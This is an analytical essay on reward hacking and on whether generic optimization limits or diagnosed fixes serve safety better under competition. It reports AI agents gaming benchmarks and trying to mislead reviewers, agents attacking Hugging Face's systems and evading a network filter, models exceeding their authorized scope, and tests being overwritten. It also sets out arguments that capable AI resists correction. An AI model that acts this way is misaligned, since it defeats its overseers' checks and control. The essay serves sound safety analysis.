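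The agents didn't have to discover any of the failures. Each one came with a name, a definition of the bad behaviour and benchmarks that Chen and colleagues had validated, so other people had already done most of the noticing and labelling. That work was essential, because when the agents had only one benchmark to improve, the result did not generalize. An unknown failure has no benchmark, so the agents would have nothing to optimize. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to predict new failures, and automatically turning a few examples of a newly found failure into a test. The study was first titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but the later title's "well-characterized" describes the result more accurately.

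The benchmark scores are also proxies, and some agents tried to game them. Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score. In others, agents imitated a benchmark's format or tried to mislead the reviewer. None of the methods reported as best came from these 39 attempts.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, are more concerned about mistakes that nobody detects. Automated research could look convincing but contain a critical error, leading developers to deploy a misaligned system they believe they have fixed. This could happen even without sabotage by the agents. Chen and colleagues consider their own setting safer because they judge repairs by benchmarks rather than people's impressions. That helps only if the benchmarks measure the failure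 properly, and OpenAI's audits show that expert review does not guarantee this.

### A break-even comparison

The following comparison is this reference's own simplification, with invented numbers. Suppose a generic limit costs *L* each time someone uses the model, and there are *N* uses. It leaves an expected harm of *H*₁ from failures it doesn't prevent. The alternative is to make *k* diagnoses at a cost of *D* each, which leaves an expected harm of *H*₂. Diagnosis is cheaper when

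*N* × *L* + *H*₁ > *k* × *D* + *H*₂.

Suppose each use of a coding model is one task and a solved task is worth $1. If the limit lowers the share of tasks solved by 2 percentage points, *L* is 2 cents. Suppose a diagnosis costs $50,000, made up of $30,000 for 200 hours of research, $12,000 for 80 hours of audits and $8,000 for computing. Suppose also that *H*₁ is $20,000 and that *H*₂ is higher, at $30,000, because other faults may remain and the developers now optimize harder.

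Suppose one diagnosis is enough. It costs $80,000 however many tasks a company runs. The limit costs a total of $22,000 for a small company that runs 100,000 tasks and about $2 million for a large company that runs 100 million. The limit is cheaper below 3 million tasks, where the two costs are equal, and the diagnosis is cheaper above that.

| Diagnoses needed | Total cost of diagnosis, including remaining harm | Tasks needed for diagnosis to be cheaper |
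|---|---|---|
| 1 | $80,000 | 3 million |
| 10 | $530,000 | 25.5 million |
| 100 | $5,030,000 | 250.5 million |

If the large company has to find a hundred separate faults, the limit becomes cheaper again. Nobody knows the number of faults, *k*, in advance, and each new training environment can add to it. Fixing a cause shared by several hacks lowers *k*, as training on easier problems may have done for Qwen3-4B.

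The result also depends on *L*. If the limit lowers the solve rate by only 0.2 points, a single diagnosis needs 30 million tasks to break even. If the limit doesn't reduce performance at all, more tasks don't bring diagnosis any closer to breaking even. *L* is very large if the limit stops the model from learning a valuable task, as the KL penalty did with the altered arithmetic symbols.

Automation lowers *D* only by reducing the cost of the steps it can do. If repairing and testing account for half of the $50,000 and agents make them almost free, the break-even point falls from 3 million tasks to 1.75 million. The remaining $25,000 pays for noticing the failure and labelling examples.

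### The price of a wrong diagnosis

A wrong diagnosis that developers catch during testing raises *D*. If half of all attempted repairs fail the test and each attempt costs the full $50,000, each successful repair costs $100,000 on average. The break-even point then rises to 5.5 million tasks.

An error that testing doesn't catch raises *H*₂, and this can be much more expensive. Suppose there is a probability *m* that the developers remove the limit after a repair that didn't work, and that the model then does 20 cents of additional harm per task. With one diagnosis, the condition becomes

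*N* × ($0.02 − *m* × $0.20) > $60,000,

where $60,000 is the cost of the diagnosis plus the difference between *H*₂ and *H*₁. The break-even point is 6 million tasks if *m* is 5% and 30 million if it is 9%. At 10% or more, diagnosis is never cheaper, because the expected harm per task is at least as large as the performance that the limit would have cost. Further use then adds to the loss.

This assumes nobody ever notices the mistake. If developers discover it after a million tasks and pay for a second, correct diagnosis, the break-even point at *m* = 10% is 4.25 million tasks. Continuing to audit after a repair can therefore be worth more than making the first diagnosis slightly more accurate.

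The risk also grows with the number of repairs. If each of ten diagnoses has an independent 5% chance of an undetected error, the chance that at least one is wrong is 40%. Developers who are unsure of a repair can pay 2 cents per task to keep the limit while they gather evidence, then remove it.

### When a failure allows no second attempt

Maier and colleagues raise an objection that the break-even comparison doesn't handle well. They argue that a trained model always differs somewhat from what its developers intended, because training data and computing power are finite and nobody can write down human preferences exactly. Whether further optimization then helps or harms depends on how heavy-tailed the errors are relative to the goal. Developers can't measure this without a mathematical description of the true goal, which they don't have, so they can't tell in advance when optimization will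 start to do harm.

Maier and colleagues expect a capable system that acts on its own to fail by resisting correction. Staying in operation and gaining resources help with almost any goal, so strong optimization would favour systems that resist. Past some level of capability, people could no longer regain control, so Maier and colleagues want developers to stop training early or restrict the model's capacity.

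If they are right, developers can't rely on diagnosis for the most serious failures, because they usually learn about a fault by watching it happen and can't study and repair one that has already put the system beyond their control. An average cost is also a poor guide when one outcome is so much worse than the rest. Suppose loss of control would cost $1 trillion. In the example with 100 million tasks and one diagnosis, the limit costs about $1.94 million more than diagnosis, so it would be worth having if it reduced the probability of that outcome by two in a million, a difference too small for any feasible audit to measure.

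But developers who can't locate the breaking point also don't know where to put the limit. Suppose the true reward follows the best-of-*n* curve from Gao and colleagues, and developers know only that it peaks somewhere between 1 and 100 nats from the reference policy. A cap at 1 nat is safe, but if the peak is at 100, it allows only 19% of the possible gain. A cap at 10 nats would allow 53% in that case. If the peak is at 1 nat, though, optimizing up to the 10-nat cap would leave the true reward well below its starting value, assuming the curve continued that far. If the developers can't rule out a peak at 0.01 nats, the safe cap falls to 0.01 nats, which allows only 2% of the possible gain if the peak is at 100.

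Choosing a safety margin requires some prior knowledge. The quantilizer's bound, the early-stopping rule and the occupancy penalty all need an estimate of either the harm in trusted behaviour or the proxy's error. That estimate requires reliable labels, and the effort of getting them should count against the limit when comparing it with finding the cause. Restricting a model's capacity has the same difficulty. Maier and colleagues say that the level of capability at which control fails can't be located in advance, and they don't give a rule for choosing the margin.

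Limits still have the advantage that developers can set a quantilizer without having seen the failure it has to prevent or knowing its cause, because they can audit the trusted distribution before they optimize anything. But rare harms remain hard to measure, and if the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, a cap on KL divergence may offer no protection, whatever its value.

The case for a very tight limit also depends on how likely the irreversible outcome is. Maier and colleagues call the harmful regime a plausible default, but the mathematical results they use cover only particular families of distributions. The further step from that regime to loss of control assumes that capable systems tend to seek power and self-preservation, which some philosophers dispute. These doubts weaken the argument for restraining every optimized system, but they weaken it less for a system that could take irreversible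 actions, because even a small probability of an irreversible outcome is enough to justify a tight limit.

Developers can also restrict what a system can affect without restricting how hard they optimize it. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been isolated from the internet as intended. Isolation doesn't require an explanation of why a model attacks real systems, and it doesn't have to reduce the model's skill at the exercise. It also keeps some failures reversible, so developers can observe and diagnose them. But someone has to configure it correctly, and in these exercises nobody noticed for months that the connection was open.

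## Does competition make generic limits unsustainable?

A limit that lowers performance on every task makes a company's model worse. Customers move to a rival without the limit, and the company loosens it to win them back. Fixing a diagnosed failure without lowering performance loses no customers, so the company has less reason to remove the fix. If this argument is right, generic limits can't last in a competitive market, even where everyone would be better off with them.

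An invented example shows when the argument holds. Two companies sell coding models, and each earns $50 million a year while both use a limit. A company that drops its limit takes $15 million of business from one that keeps it, but the extra reward hacking costs it $5 million in refunds, repairs and lost trust. If only one company drops the limit, it earns $60 million and its rival earns $35 million. If both drop it, each earns $45 million, which is $5 million less than if both had kept it. Even so, each company earns more by dropping the limit, whatever its rival does.

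The result reverses if hacking costs the company more than the $15 million it gains. If hacking costs $20 million, a company that drops its limit alone earns $45 million, which is less than it would have earned by keeping the limit. Harm to other people doesn't affect this calculation unless a court or regulator makes the company pay for it.

### Google DeepMind's judgement

Google DeepMind's researchers don't expect the safety benefit of general limits on optimization to justify the lost performance, though they don't base this on market pressure. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, they discuss satisficers and quantilizers, which rest on the idea that a system has to optimize harder to find a hack than to find the behaviour its developers want. They object that such methods restrict an agent's planning and execution everywhere. They give no measurements, and their judgement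 concerns limits on a running system, so it doesn't directly cover a KL penalty during training.

They are more hopeful about training agents with a shorter planning horizon. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed a version called myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent chooses each action to maximize its immediate reward plus the rewards it expects later. Under MONA, training replaces the later rewards with an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be:

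ordinary training: *r*ᵢ + expected later rewards

MONA: *r*ᵢ + *a*ᵢ,

where *r*ᵢ is the immediate reward for step *i* and *a*ᵢ is the overseer's approval.

Suppose a model first writes tests and then writes a program to pass them. Valid tests earn 1 point, and a program that passes them earns another. The model passes thorough tests 60% of the time and trivial ones every time. Under ordinary training, thorough tests earn 1.6 points on average and trivial tests earn 2, so the model learns to write trivial tests. Under MONA, the point for passing doesn't count towards the test-writing step. If the overseer adds 0.5 points for good coverage and 0.1 for poor coverage, thorough tests earn 1.5 points and trivial ones earn 1.1.

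Farquhar and colleagues ran this kind of experiment with models based on Gemini 1.5 Flash. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were trivial to pass because they all had the same correct output. The MONA model earned less measured reward but did much better on separate, high-quality tests (the graphs show ten runs of each method). A company that compared the two models by measured reward would have rejected the better one. A useful limit is therefore a competitive disadvantage only if customers or developers judge models by a score that hacking can raise.

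MONA reduces performance in a different way, by keeping the agent from learning strategies that the overseer can't understand, including very good ones. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that leading players first took for a blunder and later recognized as brilliant. An overseer who shared their first impression would not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues propose MONA for systems with strongly superhuman abilities. They do not recommend it for today's systems, because they consider the current risks too limited to justify losing such strategies.

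The method also doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step, such as a flattering answer, and hacks over several steps can return if the overseer bases approval on observed results. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) describes the resulting difficulty for an agent that designs scientific experiments. An overseer who rewards statistically significant results encourages false discoveries, but one who checks only that the agent followed its registered plan may keep it from discovering anything.

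### Why developers dropped the KL penalty

Training reports provide a more direct test, because many developers have removed one generic limit, the KL penalty. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an influential reasoning model trained with this penalty. Several teams that built on this work left the penalty out.

The table compares the reasons given in seven later reports: *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University; *MiMo* (2025), from Xiaomi; *GLM-4.5* (2025) and *GLM-5* (2026), from the Chinese company Z.ai; *Olmo 3* (2025), from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI; *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025); and *Aryabhata 2* (2026), on a model for science and maths problems.

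| Report | KL penalty | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| *DAPO* | Removed | Training for long reasoning can move the model far from its starting point, so the restriction is unnecessary |
| *MiMo* | Removed | The model reaches its full potential, and training stays stable |
| *GLM-4.5* | Removed | None in the description of the algorithm |
| *Olmo 3* | Removed | Common practice; it allows freer updates and did not cause overoptimization or instability |
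| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | Different strengths for different subjects | A weak penalty, or none, can give better results in subjects such as maths |
| *GLM-5* | Removed | Faster improvement |
| *Aryabhata 2* | Removed | Two processors did not have enough memory for a second copy of the model |

None of these reasons mentions a rival, but competition could still have played a part, since a company under pressure would also want faster improvement and might not say why. *DAPO* does describe an effort to catch up. The team's first run scored 30 points on AIME 2024, a demanding maths competition, while DeepSeek had reached 47 with the same base model. The team's final version scored 50 in half as many training steps as DeepSeek's. But the Allen Institute has no commercial product to defend, and the *Aryabhata 2* team ran out of memory, so competition can't be the whole explanation.

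There is better evidence that the penalty held back learning. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce that model, describes a comparison by the developers of the Skywork-OR1 model. With the penalty, the KL divergence between their model and the reference policy soon fell towards zero, and the model's AIME score levelled off. They then trained without it. Developers of the Open-Reasoner-Zero model found that the penalty kept responses from growing longer, which matters when a model needs more text to work through a problem. But two other projects in the survey, Light-R1 and Logic-RL, kept the penalty and still reported substantial gains.

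Not every team separately measured the effect of removing the KL penalty. *DAPO* lists the changes that account for its rise from 30 to 50 points, and removing the penalty isn't among them. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the trend toward removing it to complaints that it slows training and may not improve performance.

Better rewards may also have made the penalty seem less necessary. *DAPO* avoided learned reward models because models often learn to hack them, and instead checked final answers against a rule. It also rewrote maths problems so that every answer was a whole number, because software makes mistakes when it compares complicated formulas. The same project therefore fixed a diagnosed problem in the verifier and removed the generic limit. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) gives a similar reason for using automatic checks, which is that errors in a learned reward model could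 dominate training.

This fits the theory that a sounder reward can withstand more optimization, but the reports don't make that connection. *DAPO* justifies removing the penalty by how far the model has to move, and its argument doesn't depend on the accuracy of the rule. *GLM-5* uses judge models for some of the rewards in the stage that has no KL penalty. Ackermann and colleagues warn that this combination risks reward hacking, and their larger Qwen model collapsed when trained with a judge. *GLM-5* still reports stable gains in all four subjects of that stage, so the outcome probably depends on the quality of the judge.

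### The limits that developers kept

*DAPO*, *GLM-5* and *Olmo 3* all removed the KL penalty but kept clipping, which reduces the incentive to change the probability of a token (a word or other short piece of text) too much in one update. With the usual setting of 0.2, training stops encouraging an increase once the new probability is 1.2 times the old one. A token with a probability of 1% can therefore rise to about 1.2%, while one at 90% can rise almost to certainty. *DAPO* found that this kept rare tokens rare and made the model's responses too alike, so it raised the upper limit to 1.28 times the old probability. *GLM-5* used the same value.

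Clipping helps keep training stable but doesn't hold the model close to behaviour that developers trust. It compares the model with a recent version of itself, so many small steps can still take it any distance from the original. A KL term can also help keep training stable. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), removing a penalty for moving away from the most recent version made training collapse when rewards were rare. According to *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026), the training objective for the Chinese company Moonshot AI's Kimi models already contains a KL term, and it works even when the training responses come from an older version of the model.

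Developers therefore kept limits that helped them train a better model and dropped one they thought made this harder. Competition could produce this pattern, but so could ordinary engineering. Either way, developers don't have this reason to keep a limit that improves only safety.

Developers can also overlook a limit's benefits when they decide to remove it. Dymetman points to evidence that training on pass/fail rewards often improves a model's first answer but reduces the range of problems it can solve when given many attempts, sometimes to below the original model's range. A pass/fail reward gives the same score to a model that always repeats one correct answer as to one that finds many. In theory, a KL penalty favours the more varied model. A company that competes on single-answer scores would not see the loss of range in those scores.

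A better-targeted limit may face less competitive pressure. In an experiment in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a stronger KL penalty reduced hacking mainly by preventing useful learning, while a more selective penalty kept the accuracy gains.

### The pauses of 2026

A pause is the most extreme generic limit because it stops all optimization, whatever the fault turns out to be. A company that pauses loses time, which a rival can use to get ahead.

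Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026 is the clearest sign that competition matters. The company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, and Transformer, in *The end of voluntary pauses*, reported that it had dropped the pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change shows that Anthropic was unwilling to promise to pause alone, but not what the company would do when something went wrong.

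Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some of their work that summer. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models for deployment. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

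Investigators had established part of the cause by then. On 26 August, METR published an independent investigation which found that the attack seemed mainly intended to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. OpenAI restarted the large run two days later. The dates don't show whether it waited for this finding, and the finding doesn't explain why training had produced agents that would attack another company to achieve their aim.

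Another failure followed about three weeks after the restart. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, September 2026) reported that an agent in a training run got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. It told the Associated Press that it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. Better isolation could meet that condition without a full diagnosis.

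OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to Reuters (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). A company that put competition above everything else would not have done this, but the decision may also have served OpenAI's commercial interests, because a model that exceeds its instructions is a poor product.

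*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) reports that Anthropic halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. The pause gave the company time to investigate, but its September assessment explained only part of the failure, and the root cause of the models' biased reasoning remained unknown.

These cases count against the strongest version of the competitive argument, because leading companies did accept delays. But the August pauses lasted only weeks, covered only some of the companies' work, and followed failures. A generic limit has to stay in place when nothing is visibly wrong, which is harder to defend to customers and investors. The two companies also paused in the same summer, so neither faced a main rival that had no delays of its own.

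### When can a limit survive competition?

Reward hacking often makes a product worse, and customers may then prefer the restrained model. A programmer whose coding assistant overwrites the tests soon finds that the program doesn't work. *GLM-4.5* describes a developer's effort to fix visible faults of this kind. Its models sometimes mixed languages, repeated themselves or made formatting mistakes, often in fewer than 1% of outputs. The team collected prompts likely to trigger these faults and trained on them, because penalizing such rare faults during general training was inefficient.

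But customers can't penalize a developer for faults they don't notice, and they may reward faults they like. Human raters tend to favour answers that agree with them, so a flattering model can win customers with worse advice. In that case, competition favours developers who let the model learn to flatter over those who limit optimization.

Developers can reduce the commercial disadvantage by confining a limit to high-stakes uses. If a limit lowers the success rate by 2 percentage points but applies to only 5% of tasks, the average loss is 0.1 points, which few customers would notice. DeepSeek already varies KL strength by subject, but to improve performance. For this to work for safety, developers need to know where serious failures will occur. Anthropic's incidents happened in exercises that the company believed had no connection to the outside world, so it might not have classed them as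 high-stakes.

A rule that binds every competitor removes the competitive disadvantage of a limit. In the example with two companies, an agreement to keep the limit leaves each with $50 million instead of $45 million, and if an inspector can check compliance, neither has to trust the other. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* calls for shared standards to prevent competitive pressure from causing a race to the bottom on safety. Customers would still get a less capable model, and a company outside the agreement could still take business from those inside it.

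A rule that set a minimum strength for the KL penalty would restrict some companies far more than others, because the penalty's effect depends on the size of the reward. It would also be hard to enforce, since outsiders couldn't tell from a model's answers what setting its developer had used. Regulators could more easily set a maximum rate of reward hacking and require independent audits of the finished model. Each company could then choose between a generic limit and fixes for diagnosed failures, and those that found fixes with few side effects would give up less performance.

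### Pressure on diagnosis

Competition also weakens diagnosis, because finding faults takes time and skilled staff, and outsiders can't easily tell how hard a company looked. Farquhar and colleagues describe the usual response to reward hacking as patching, in which developers notice bad behaviour and change the reward to stop encouraging it. Patching works only for behaviour that developers can detect, so a company that looks less carefully will find fewer faults and may believe its model is safer.

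Developers may also declare a repair successful too early. Suppose ten reviewers each check 16 programs a day. To be 95% confident that the hacking rate is below 1%, they need to check 300 programs and find no hacking, which takes about two days. The same confidence that the rate is below 0.1% requires 3,000 such checks, which take nearly 19 days. A company whose rival has just released a better model has a strong reason to stop after 300.

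Some of the evidence developers cite for removing limits could have this problem. *GLM-4.5* reports no clear sign of reward hacking during about 1,000 steps of training to follow instructions, and the model's score on a separate benchmark rose along with the reward. Checking the benchmark is more useful than checking the reward alone, but it covers only one kind of task and would miss a hack that raises both scores.

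A company can avoid relying on a hurried diagnosis by keeping the limit until it finishes the longer audit. If it runs 100 million tasks a year and the limit costs 2 cents a task in lost performance, the extra 17 days cost about $93,000. The company may worry more about customers who leave during those 17 days and don't come back. Competition increases that loss, so the pressure to remove a limit before anyone has confirmed the repair is greatest when rivals are close.
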